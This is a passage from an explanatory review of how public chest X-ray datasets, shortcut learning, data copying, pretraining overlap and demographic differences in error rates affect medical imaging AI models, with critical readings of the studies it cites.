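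Performance also fell sharply when the researchers trained models on the Spanish data and tested them on the other images. The Spanish set was supposed to be the cleaner of the two, because one research team had published both its parts, PadChest and BIMCV-COVID-19+, and all the patients came from one region. But PadChest came from one hospital and BIMCV-COVID-19+ from several, and the two collections covered different years, which may have been enough for the models to tell them apart.

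A model's performance can fall at a new hospital for reasons other than shortcuts. Simpler models, which should pick up fewer quirks in the data, fell just as far, so excess complexity probably wasn't the cause. "COVID-19" may also have meant different things in the two sets. Images in journal articles tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting a radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the performance gap remained.

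The researchers then looked for the shortcuts. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's score, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows left over from journal figures, and the letters technologists place on a radiograph to mark left or right. To test whether these letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between one image with COVID-19 and one without. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

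The swaps in these figures involved only a few images, so they show that the models could use the letters and the shoulders but don't measure the average effect. The models were also reconstructions. DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers tend to publish directions for making a model rather than the model itself, and that the same directions can produce many different models. The team trained and audited hundreds of versions to allow for this. The results are strong evidence against the method but weaker evidence about any particular published model.

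External testing would not have caught every shortcut either. Models could recognize a patient's sex, and whether a radiograph was an AP or a PA view, about as well at new hospitals as at the old ones. If COVID-19 patients are more often men, or more often have AP views, at both sets of hospitals, a model can rely on that pattern and still pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not measure how much of the half that remained in external testing came from shortcuts.

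They advise, according to Physics World, that every hospital in a study contribute images both with and without COVID-19. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* offers some support for this. Its researchers trained models to detect one suspected shortcut at a time. They found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early open collection made by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals, including BIMCV. Images from the same Spanish project could therefore be sound in one study and misleading in another, depending on where the negative images came from.

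### How many collections could anyone trace?

Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021), in *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, tried to assess every public dataset of COVID-19 chest radiographs they could find up to March 2021. They found more than a hundred but could assess only nine. Most of the datasets used in 201 peer-reviewed papers were not among the nine.

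Nine out of a hundred is less bad than it sounds, partly because the reviewers excluded every "remix", their term for a dataset that copied, modified or merged others. A remix's risk of bias was at least as high as that of its sources. If people repost one hospital's images ten times, the total goes up by ten even if every hospital documented its patients well. The reviewers also excluded datasets with no real COVID-19 cases and collections of individual case reports. Many of the rest failed because they contained only images, or images and a note of their source.

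The picture had not improved much when Alderman, Charalambides and colleagues (2024) published *Revealing transparency gaps in publicly available COVID-19 datasets* in the *Lancet Digital Health*. They reviewed 192 datasets that developers could have used for AI during the pandemic:

| Information | Share of datasets that gave it |
|---|---|
| Country of origin | 48% |
| Age | 43% |
| Sex, gender, race or ethnicity | Under 25% |

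Details of labelling, ethical review and consent were often missing too. Many datasets reused older data in ways that Alderman and colleagues could not properly trace, and some included old chest X-rays of children with no acknowledgement of this. Ages were missing for 57% of the datasets, so a developer who wanted to avoid using children as the comparison group would often have had to judge patients' ages from the images.

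Roberts and colleagues searched for papers up to October 3, 2020, and concluded that none of the models they reviewed were of potential clinical use. They read 319 papers in full and excluded 258, mostly because the methods were described too poorly to reproduce. Of the remaining 61 (62 in the version that later reviews cite), 45 had a high risk of bias from the choice of patients alone, and another 10 gave too little information to judge that risk.

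Born, Beymer and colleagues (2021) were slightly more generous in *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, rating 12 of the 463 papers they reviewed from all of 2020 as highly mature. Almost 70% of the papers used public databases, which typically held a few hundred patients at most and little information about them. How often a paper was cited depended more on how early it appeared than on its maturity. Weak early papers therefore kept their influence, and probably helped keep their datasets in use.

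Both verdicts rest partly on problems other than lost origins. Reviewers also marked papers down for small samples, missing confidence intervals and a lack of external tests, all of which can occur even when the training data is perfectly documented. The figures are also a poor guide to how common these failures are elsewhere in radiology. Sixteen papers out of 61 is a high rate for using small children as a comparison group, but the 61 had passed a screening for good documentation and came from the first months of an emergency, when hospitals had released little data and journals were in a hurry. Nobody knows how many of the 258 rejected papers made the same mistake. The COVID-19 cases show that such errors can reach publication, but they can't be used to estimate how often the errors occur in, for example, lung-nodule models developed in an ordinary year.

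### Copies on Kaggle and Hugging Face

Copying predates the pandemic and affects well-known datasets too. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) compared ten of the most cited medical imaging datasets with ten datasets of ordinary photographs and ten of text. They searched for copies on Kaggle and on Hugging Face, a similar platform for models and data, and found duplicates, vague licenses and missing information about patients and scanners.

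People who upload a copy of a dataset often keep only the images and disease labels, which are all a programmer needs to train a model. They drop the patient numbers, which are needed to prevent the same patient's images from appearing in both the training and test data. They may also drop age and sex. Hardly anyone can restore much of the missing information by looking at a chest radiograph, the way someone could with a photograph of a street.

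A user who finds no ages in a copy may conclude that the hospital never released them, when the original download has them. Hugging Face provides a template for describing a dataset but doesn't require uploaders to fill it in. Of the platforms that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues discuss, only PhysioNet, which hosts MIMIC-CXR, consistently collects detailed documentation. Their sample of ten famous datasets is small, and some omissions from the list surprised the researchers. But people copy famous datasets most, so the sample is useful for finding the problem, though not for estimating its size.

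Copies of a dataset are also hard to recall. In June 2026, *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper about a model trained to predict strokes from photographs of faces on Kaggle (Retraction Watch, *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, 2026). Many of the faces belonged to people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by a stroke. The editors wrote that the dataset "can no longer be verified through its original source". The journal retracted two more papers that had used suspect datasets, but at least two other papers published in 2026 relied on the same stroke images. These images are photographs rather than radiographs, but they spread through the same platform.

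### Errors found after release

Some faults are discovered only after years of use, and there is no standard place to record them. The website of LIDC-IDRI, a well-known collection of lung CT scans, has notices about errors and updated labels in red type. Some of CheXpert's makers helped write a proper description of the dataset after its release, but the original dataset page doesn't link to it, so anyone who downloads CheXpert there could easily miss it.

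The living review that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues proposed in 2025 is meant to fix this. Small teams would publish what they learn about a dataset as separate documents, each with a permanent identifier. A central paper would link to the documents, and a searchable database would match findings to datasets. The working demonstration covers 16 datasets of chest X-rays and skin lesions, and 24 later contributions to them. Some of these contributions are extra annotations, such as outlines of organs, or new datasets derived from old ones, rather than errors. The project depends on volunteers, and nobody yet checks the accuracy of what they submit. It also helps only people who know which dataset they have, so somebody with a renamed copy from Kaggle might never find the right entry.

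Such a record should include, for example, which images show chest drains. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space around it. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube put through the chest wall to let the air out, and then take another radiograph to see whether the lung has expanded. The new image may still be labelled "pneumothorax", and the tube in it is much easier to detect than a thin rim of air.

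Suppose that 80 of 100 images with a pneumothorax show a drain. A model that detected only drains would have a sensitivity of 80%, which looks respectable. But it would miss all 20 untreated patients, who are the ones a warning could help. External testing at a hospital that treats patients the same way would give about the same sensitivity. To find the fault, a tester needs to know which images show a drain, or which were taken after treatment.

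Other devices can cause similar problems. Rafferty and Rajan point to pacemakers in CheXpert, which can stand in for chronic heart disease. Such examples show that a device can reveal the diagnosis, but only testing a particular model can show how heavily it relies on that device.

Wrong labels are another error that surfaces late. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review a subset of the labels in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and the radiologists disagreed with many of them. Outsiders can find the cause more easily when the hospital has released the written reports. MIMIC-CXR includes them, so a reader can tell that the labelling program was wrong about the lymphoma patient. The reports behind ChestX-ray14 are not public, so a radiologist who doubts a label can't tell whether the program misread the report or the original radiologist saw something that is no longer visible in the smaller,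 compressed copy of the image.

### Test images inside a pretrained encoder

Many developers now download a pretrained encoder and train only a small classifier themselves. Even if they carefully split their own data by patient, they may test on images that were used to train the encoder.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found a large overlap of this kind while preparing *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, which compares model performance between patient groups. One of their encoders was RAD-DINO, whose developers had pretrained it without labels on chest radiographs and released a list of the images. Lotfinia and colleagues matched this list against their own test images by file name or, for CheXpert, by patient, study and view.

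| Dataset | Test images | Also on RAD-DINO's list |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 44,636 | 40,828 |
| CheXpert | 29,318 | 29,318 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 25,596 | 25,596 |
| PadChest | 22,045 | 18,883 |
| VinDr-CXR and VinDr-PCXR | 4,397 | 0 |
| **Total** | **125,992** | **114,625** |

The pretraining data included 91 percent of the test images. For ChestX-ray14, it included the whole official test set, which the dataset's makers had released separately for testing models.

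This is a milder fault than training a classifier on the test images, since RAD-DINO's developers used no labels and the encoder could not have memorized any diagnoses. It may still produce more useful numbers for images from its pretraining than for new ones, in which case testing on the old images would make the model look better than it is. Lotfinia and colleagues did not measure this effect. As a precaution, they repeated part of their statistical analysis without RAD-DINO and a second encoder, a DenseNet-121 pretrained with labels on data that included the same four large datasets.

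Finding the overlap required a list of images, because the names of the datasets do not show which images were used. A developer who reports pretraining on ChestX-ray14, for example, may have used all of it or left out the official test set. RAD-DINO's developers made the overlap visible by publishing their list, so it would be unreasonable to judge them more harshly for it than developers who published nothing. A count for one encoder is also weak evidence of how much overlap others have. When an encoder comes without a list, the safest test images are ones its developers could not have had, such as radiographs taken after its release.

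## Comparisons of trained models between patient groups

Much of the research since 2022 that compares a model's errors between patient groups responds to two studies. One found that models missed disease more often in under-served groups, and the other found that models could predict a patient's race from an image.

### Missed disease in under-served groups

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, and on all three combined (707,626 images). The networks predicted a list of diseases and a "no finding" label, which applies when none of the disease labels is positive. The researchers were concerned with triage, where a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy has to wait longer to see a doctor. They therefore defined the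 underdiagnosis rate as the false positive rate (FPR) for "no finding", which is the share of images with some disease that the model classifies as disease-free.

This definition turns the usual meaning of a false positive upside down, so an FPR from this study can't be compared directly with an FPR for a disease:

| Label | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| "No finding" | A sick patient classified as healthy | A healthy patient classified as sick |
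| A disease | A false alarm | A missed case |

In MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis rates were higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Some combinations of these groups had even higher rates; for example, Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. CheXpert and the combined dataset showed the same pattern for sex and broadly the same for age, but in ChestX-ray14, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that this exception may be due to the small number of very old patients in that test set and the way the NIH Clinical Center selects its patients.

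Lotfinia and colleagues later reported a largest gap of 12.2 percentage points between groups defined by race and sex in MIMIC-CXR. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 1.7 points if every image were independent, or roughly 3.6 after their adjustment for repeated images of the same patient. Chance in sampling therefore doesn't explain the disparity. The original confidence intervals could not rule out that explanation, because they came from training each model five times and testing it on the same patients every time.

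Groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis, the opposite error. A model that was simply worse for a group would make more errors of both kinds, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were selectively classifying patients in the underdiagnosed groups as healthy. That describes the errors fairly, but a shared threshold also produces this pattern when one group's scores are all a little higher than another's, as in the invented example of groups A and B. The study used one threshold for everyone, chosen to maximize the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

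The researchers considered separate thresholds for each group but rejected them because small groups have too few patients to set a threshold accurately, combining attributes multiplies the number of thresholds, and racial categories have unclear boundaries. They also objected that equalizing both kinds of error could require deliberately making the model worse for some patients.

The choice of error rate can reverse which group looks disadvantaged. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated how often patients were ill when the model had predicted "no finding". By this measure, young patients did better than old ones and women did better than men. Few young patients are sick, so a "no finding" result is usually right for them, even though the model is more likely to miss a sick young patient than a sick old one.

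### Recognizing race from an image

The models in that study received only images, not the patients' race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, tested whether models could identify race from images alone. They trained models to predict self-reported race from chest radiographs in MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a collection from Emory University. The AUROC for recognizing Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99 in internal testing and between 0.96 and 0.98 when a model trained on one collection was tested on another. Models also distinguished Black from white patients on chest CT, with an AUROC of 0.96 internally and 0.87 to 0.90 externally, and on mammograms, with an AUROC of 0.81.

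Radiologists are not known to be able to recognize race from medical images, so the researchers looked for an explanation of how the models did it. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the disease labels reached at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include the bones, made little difference to the models' performance. In most cases one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. The models even recognized race in images that the team had filtered until its own radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays.

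The chest radiograph finding may not hold for every kind of image, because results differ for heart ultrasound. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos, including at a second institution. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well between institutions. The paper's experiments suggest that the models predicted race through other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

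Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they established no new disparities in performance, but they write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. This goes beyond what their experiments tested. Training a model to predict race shows that the information is in the image, but not that a model trained to detect pneumonia uses it.

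One way to test whether a disease model uses race is to freeze its trained encoder and fit a new classifier that predicts race from the encoder's output. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain why this test can mislead. If the new classifier succeeds, the encoder's output contains information about race, but the model's original classifier may not use that information. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports such information in models for several chest, eye and skin tasks.

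Suppose an encoder turns each image into two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which vary independently and by the same amount. The disease classifier uses their sum, and race can be predicted from their difference. The sum and the difference are uncorrelated, so the disease score contains no information about race, even though the two numbers together do. A race classifier can therefore succeed both in this harmless case and in a harmful one where the disease score is related to race.

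### Prevalence, labels, age and the X-ray view

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, dispute the interpretation of the underdiagnosis study. Without claiming that its models were fair, they argue that the groups differed in ways that would produce unequal error rates even if the models were unbiased, and that the test data could not show whether those differences or model bias explained the results.

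One difference is prevalence. In CheXpert, 7% of the images of white women over 40 are labelled "no finding", compared with 21% of those of Black women under 40. Imagine an ambiguous image whose appearance is five times as common among images labelled "no finding" as among the others. By Bayes' rule, the odds of "no finding" are the group's starting odds multiplied by five:

- White woman over 40: (0.07 ÷ 0.93) × 5 = 0.38, a probability of 27%
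- Black woman under 40: (0.21 ÷ 0.79) × 5 = 1.33, a probability of 57%

At a threshold of 0.5, a model that could tell the groups apart and estimated both probabilities correctly would classify only the younger woman as healthy, and it would miss her illness if she were sick. A model can therefore have accurate probabilities and still have a higher underdiagnosis rate in groups with less disease. This is one way that information about age or race in the image could affect the result even if the labels had no errors.

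Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when prevalence differs, because a missed diagnosis harms the patient whatever its cause. That is true, but the cause determines the remedy. According to Bernhardt and colleagues, developers can correct for prevalence by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds. Wrong labels, however, usually require relabeling the images.

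Wrong labels also distort measured error rates. Suppose a group has 100 sick patients and 100 healthy ones, and doctors missed the disease in 20 of the sick patients and labelled their images "no finding". A model that copied the doctors' labels exactly would have a measured underdiagnosis rate of zero, although it missed a fifth of the sick patients. A model that diagnosed every patient correctly would disagree with those 20 labels and appear to overdiagnose the group.

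Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues drew their training and test images at random from the same datasets, so any such errors were in both. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that anyone who trusts the test labels enough to measure underdiagnosis must also trust the training labels, and so can't blame those labels for the model's bias. There is evidence of label errors, but not of how they differ between groups. The CheXpert labelling program had an F1 score of only 0.76 for "no finding" when its makers compared it with radiologists.

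Glocker and colleagues measured how much the make-up of the test set affected differences in error rates between racial groups. In CheXpert, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than white and Asian patients. Pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, appeared in 33% of Black patients' images, 41% of white patients' and 42% of Asian patients'. In MIMIC-CXR the figures were 16%, 27% and 27%. The researchers resampled the test sets with replacement so that the groups had similar ages and rates of disease. The differences in error rates shrank but did not disappear. The remaining differences might come from the model, from the labels, which resampling does not change, or from unrecorded differences between the groups.

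The way technologists take an image can also affect gaps between patient groups. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Lotter (2024) reduced an underdiagnosis gap between racial groups by setting a separate threshold for each radiograph view. This avoids several objections to setting thresholds by race, because hospitals already know whether an image is AP or PA, there are many images of each, and the model doesn't have to treat patients differently by race.

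### 117 models at two hospitals

These objections came mostly from work on one or two models. Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the pattern was general. For each of 13 findings, they fitted a simple classifier to the output of each of nine public encoders, which gave 117 models. Each model had one threshold for all patients, set to reach 80% sensitivity on the tuning data. The researchers compared racial groups within each of two datasets, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford. They measured each difference as the highest group's value minus the lowest group's.

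| Difference between racial groups | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC difference | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median AUROC difference | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant FPR difference | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median FPR difference, per 100 images without the finding | 12 | 6 |
| Median expected by chance | 4 | 3 |
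| Models with a significant sensitivity difference | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |

FPR here is again the false positive rate for a disease, not for "no finding". For the median model at the Boston hospital, the group with the highest FPR had 12 more false positives per 100 images without the disease than the group with the lowest.

The "expected by chance" rows are needed because the highest of several values minus the lowest is always above zero unless all the values are identical. To estimate how large a difference chance would produce, Lotfinia and colleagues drew a new set of test patients 1,000 times, with replacement. Each time they drew a patient, they included all of that patient's images. For each draw they calculated

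Δ° = max(*m*ⱼ\* − *m*ⱼ) − min(*m*ⱼ\* − *m*ⱼ)

where *m*ⱼ is group *j*'s value on the full test set and *m*ⱼ\* is its value in the new draw. Subtracting *m*ⱼ removes any real difference between the groups and leaves only the variation from the choice of patients. A difference was significant if few of the 1,000 draws produced one as large, after a correction for the number of models tested.

The MIMIC-CXR test set has about four images per patient, and a scarred lung that causes one false positive will probably cause others in the same patient's images. When the researchers shuffled the race labels among patients, so that no real difference remained, a test that treated every image as independent found a "significant" FPR difference 52% of the time. Drawing whole patients instead of individual images reduced this to 5%, the expected rate for a test at the 5% level. Studies that treat images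 as independent may therefore report many disparities that are due to chance.

#### Why combining hospitals misleads

When Lotfinia and colleagues analyzed all the test patients together, 40 of the 117 models had a significant difference in AUROC between racial groups. But the proportion of patients from each hospital varied widely between the groups. All 552 Hispanic patients and 75% of the Black patients were from the Boston dataset, while 77% of the Asian patients were from Stanford.

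If a model had a false positive rate of 10% for every race in Boston and 40% for every race at Stanford, its combined rate would be about 17% for Black patients and 33% for Asian patients, because a larger share of the Asian patients came from Stanford. One of the actual models, for pneumothorax, had a false positive rate of 34% on Asian patients' images and 11% on Hispanic patients' images in the combined data. Some of that gap may come from differences between the two hospitals.

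However, part of the change in the AUROC results comes from the smaller samples. The median AUROC difference was about the same in MIMIC-CXR alone (0.060) as in the combined data (0.059), but the difference expected by chance rose from 0.035 to 0.046. In CheXpert, the observed difference fell to almost exactly the chance level, but that dataset had only three of the four racial groups, which by itself tends to reduce the gap between the highest and lowest values.

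#### Why a non-significant difference is not equality

The critical value is roughly the smallest difference that would count as significant before the correction for multiple tests. For AUROC in MIMIC-CXR, its median was 0.082, above the median observed difference of 0.060. A true gap of 0.05 could easily go undetected and might matter to patients.

An experiment with artificial errors gives a rough idea of how often the test would detect a real difference between groups. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels and then added random noise to the scores of the smallest group, which made the model rank that group's images less accurately. The test detected the difference 25% of the time when the noise produced a median AUROC difference of 0.042, and 64% of the time when it produced one of 0.078. These figures are for the two hospitals combined and before the correction, so the chance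 of detection within one hospital would probably be lower. The researchers state that their results do not establish equal performance, and they call for larger studies with a margin fixed in advance.

The same caution applies to sensitivity, the measure most relevant to missed disease. Sensitivity is harder to estimate than FPR because there are usually far fewer images with a finding than without it. Neither hospital had a significant racial difference in sensitivity, but the observed values were sometimes far apart. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median sensitivity was 50% for Hispanic patients and 70% for white patients, and the median FPR was 13% and 28%, respectively.

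Groups with lower false positive rates (FPRs) tended to have more missed cases. In 60 of the 117 models in MIMIC-CXR, the same racial group had both the lowest FPR and the lowest sensitivity, about twice as many as expected by chance. That group was often Hispanic patients in MIMIC-CXR and Black patients in CheXpert. This pattern agrees in direction with the original underdiagnosis findings and fits the explanation that one group's scores are lower overall. Lotfinia and colleagues advise developers to examine thresholds before retraining a model. This is sensible because checking a threshold takes little work, but they did not test whether changing thresholds would remove the differences without harming anyone.

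#### Age, insurance and sex

Comparing patients with the same view and in the same age band reduced the number of models with a significant race difference in FPR from 114 to 88. (The 114 is based on the average of the two hospitals' differences, so it doesn't match either column of the table.) View and age may explain some of the gaps, but the number may also have fallen because each comparison included fewer patients.

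Age explained much more of the difference between insurance groups. Patients aged 60 or over contributed 81% of the images of people with Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for older people, but only 28% of those of people with Medicaid. Within hospitals, 116 models had a significant FPR difference by insurance, compared with only 18 within age bands. Smaller samples can't be the main reason for this drop, because the median difference also fell, from 8.9 points (2.0 expected by chance) to 6.3 points (5.4 expected by chance). An apparent disadvantage for poorer patients in such data could largely be a difference between younger and older patients.

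Age was an exception to the general pattern. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models ranked images significantly better for some age bands than for others. A shared shift in scores cannot explain this difference. Sex differences in AUROC were significant only in PadChest, in 8 of 54 models. Seven of those eight detected an enlarged heart, and they performed better in women.

#### Race-balanced pretraining

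Lotfinia and colleagues also pretrained 22 encoders, six of them on a subset of MIMIC-CXR with equal numbers of images from five racial categories. Comparing these six with encoders pretrained on the ordinary mix seems to directly test whether unbalanced training data causes the gaps. The median FPR difference within hospitals was 9.6 points for models with the balanced encoders and 8.9 for models with the others. Balancing significantly changed the FPR difference in 15 of 78 matching pairs, increasing it in seven and reducing it in eight.

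But they balanced only the encoder's data and fitted every classifier on the same ordinary mix of patients, so any imbalance that affects the classifier remained. Balancing also cut the pretraining set from 180,300 images to 27,880, and all 22 encoders started from one already pretrained on general images.

Models built on an encoder with random settings, which had never been trained on any image, had a median FPR difference of 9.3 points, about the same as the other models. The gap can therefore arise without a biased encoder. It could come from the classifier's training data, the test labels, or real differences between the patients.

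### A comparison with radiologists

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that missed-case rates differed more between patient groups for the model CheXzero than for three radiologists, especially between white men and Black women. The comparison is relevant because a model's disparity may matter less if the doctors it assists have the same one. CheXzero was trained to match radiographs with their written reports, so it can detect diseases without any training on disease labels. On 666 CheXpert images, it did about as well as the radiologists or better, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for three findings.

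This comparison is useful because the model and the radiologists read the same images, but it favors the radiologists in two ways. Other radiologists supplied the reference standard, so a bias that radiologists share would not appear as an error. The researchers also averaged the three readers' results, which reduces chance differences, while the model had only one set of results at one threshold.

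Some of the statistics are hard to believe. The paper gives *p*-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, although 666 images contain few cases of any one finding in a group such as Black women. The test probably treated the 1,000 random resamples of the images as separate observations. In PadChest, the paper reports a 100-point gap between young and very old patients for breathing tubes in the neck. A gap that large means the model missed every case in one group and none in the other, which is most likely when a group has very few cases.

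The larger MIMIC-CXR comparison is more convincing. The underdiagnosis rate for "no finding" differed by around 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80, with more than 25,000 images in each group. CheXzero was trained without disease labels, so errors in a labelling program can't have affected its training. Omissions in the radiologists' reports could have, and differences in prevalence are another possible explanation for the gap.

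### Changing the patient's race in the text

In all of these studies, patients of different races also differ in other ways. Language models allow a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can change "Black" to "white" in a case description and change nothing else. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, did this with 286 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*. They varied the patient in each case across four races or ethnicities and two sexes, and asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a diagnosis. The models received either a written description of the images or the images themselves, with three styles of prompt.

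Horiuchi and colleagues found statistically significant differences in 14 of the 288 comparisons between groups, and conclude that the models showed racial and sex biases. But they counted any *p*-value below 0.05 as significant and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Even if race and sex had no effect, 5% of the comparisons, or about 14, would be expected to be significant by chance.

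The study's suggestion that asking a model to reason step by step reduces bias is based on the same counts. The basic prompt gave ten significant differences, a prompt to repeat the diagnosis and reconcile the answers gave four, and the step-by-step prompt gave none. Chance would give about five for each. Ten is somewhat high and zero somewhat low, but such swings are not surprising because the same answers for Black patients appear in several comparisons. The study doesn't rule out small biases, and its design is worth repeating with a planned analysis. The quiz cases were also online before the models' training ended, so the models may have memorized some diagnoses.

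This experiment tests the effect of words in a prompt. It can't show whether a model reads a Black patient's radiograph less accurately, because the radiograph stayed the same when the label changed.

### Reviews that combine the studies

*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) examined 87 publications but did not average their results into a single figure for how biased medical AI is. Five imaging studies looked similar enough to combine, but they measured different things: one used the FPR for "no finding", another used gaps in sensitivity, and another used the accuracy of models under artificially induced bias. Averaging different measures can produce a misleading figure. The invented groups A and B have equal AUROCs and a 20-point gap in both sensitivity and FPR, so the mean of the three gaps is about 13 points, which doesn't match any of them.

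The review's headline range is a sensitivity gap of 6 to 28 percentage points across sex, age and race in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. This range should also be read with care, because all six figures behind it come from a single study by Kurian and colleagues. The review also reports that "data representation" made up 38% of the sources of bias it coded. As Alluhaibi acknowledges, this figure reflects how often publications mentioned the subject, not how much of any disparity it caused. One person extracted all the data without a second check, but the decision not to pool is still sound because it depends on what the studies measured rather than on the exact numbers. Only 36% of the publications reported the decision threshold and how it was chosen, so many of the gaps would be hard to interpret even individually.

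Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, are less careful about which studies they combine. Their exclusion criteria rule out non-imaging AI, narrative reviews, studies only of children, and tools that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not cleared, but their inclusion criteria allow several of these. Their 27 studies include studies of models that predict death or sepsis from health records, a narrative review of commercial software, and a study of how long children wait in emergency departments.

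Ojukwu and colleagues nevertheless state in their review that FDA-cleared imaging tools perform differently across racial groups. Their evidence includes the study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who trained their own research models and tested no product, and a breast ultrasound study whose title describes a validation of "racial and ethnic non-bias". Ojukwu and colleagues concede in their limitations that the evidence goes beyond cleared radiology tools, but a reader of the main findings could easily miss this. Products on sale would have to be tested to find out whether they show such gaps.

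### What these comparisons cannot show about causes

Lotfinia and colleagues warn that a significant difference between patient groups doesn't identify its cause or prove that a model is unfair. If a model produced 12 more false alarms per 100 images for white patients than for Hispanic patients at the same hospital, any of three causes could explain the difference. The white patients may be older or sicker, so their lungs look more like diseased lungs. Radiologists may have left minor findings out of white patients' reports more often, so correct detections would be counted as false alarms. Or the model may have learned from the training data that white patients at that hospital have the disease more often.

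Comparing patients of the same age, or radiographs taken from the same view, removes only recorded differences between the groups. The public datasets don't reliably record how ill a patient was or why a doctor ordered the radiograph. Researchers also can't use a test set with doubtful labels to measure how unreliable those labels are.

The most familiar explanation for a model doing worse on a group is that the training data contained too few people from that group. These studies could partly test this, because too few examples should make the model worse at ranking the group's images, which would lower its AUROC for that group. Neither American hospital had a significant racial difference in AUROC, which counts somewhat against the explanation there, but the tests were too weak to exclude a moderate effect.

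*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a method that varies how strongly a model encodes an attribute, such as age, and measures how unequal its performance is each time. If the disparity rises and falls with the encoding, the model is probably using the attribute as a shortcut. The method doesn't show where the shortcut came from. To find out whether the mix of patients in the training data causes a gap, a researcher has to train models on different mixes and test them all on the same patients.

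## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers who train models on different mixes of patients usually change only one group's share of the training images and keep the total number of images and the test patients the same. If the models get better at reading women's images as the share of women rises, the change in the mix is the cause.

Because the total number of images stays the same, every extra image of a woman replaces an image of a man. The design therefore tests whether a model learns to read women's images better from women's images than from men's. It doesn't measure the effect of adding women's images to a hospital's existing data.

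### Training on one sex and testing on the other

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect 14 findings in ChestX-ray14. Images of women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each training set. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data, each of 48,568 images, and tested the models on men and women separately. They also checked the results on CheXpert and with two other network designs.

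The men's and women's portions had the same number of images of each disease, so differences in prevalence can't explain the results. The choice of threshold can't explain them either, because the performance measure was AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

Models trained only on men had a lower AUROC on women's images than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men's images. When one sex supplied a quarter of the training images, its average AUROC across the diseases was still significantly lower than with an even mix. But an even mix worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone, so replacing half of the women's images with men's did not measurably reduce performance for women. Larrazabal and colleagues conclude that diversity itself adds information. The result also fits a more modest explanation, that once a model has enough images of women, additional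 ones help little more than images of men.

The article shows the size of the drop only in charts. Its text instead gives significance levels, which indicate how consistently one mix beat another across the 20 splits, not how much the difference would matter to patients. The splits draw on the same 30,805 people, so they aren't 20 independent experiments. The effect went in the same direction in two datasets and three network designs, which is better evidence than the significance levels.

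Larrazabal and colleagues tested larger sex imbalances than those in most real datasets. Their mildest imbalance was 75% to 25%, while the most uneven of the 13 chest radiograph datasets whose sex balance Yi, Kim and colleagues could find was 69.7% male. The experiment shows that a shortage of one sex can make a model worse for that sex, but not that this happens with the datasets people actually use.

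### Gaps that remain after the mix changes

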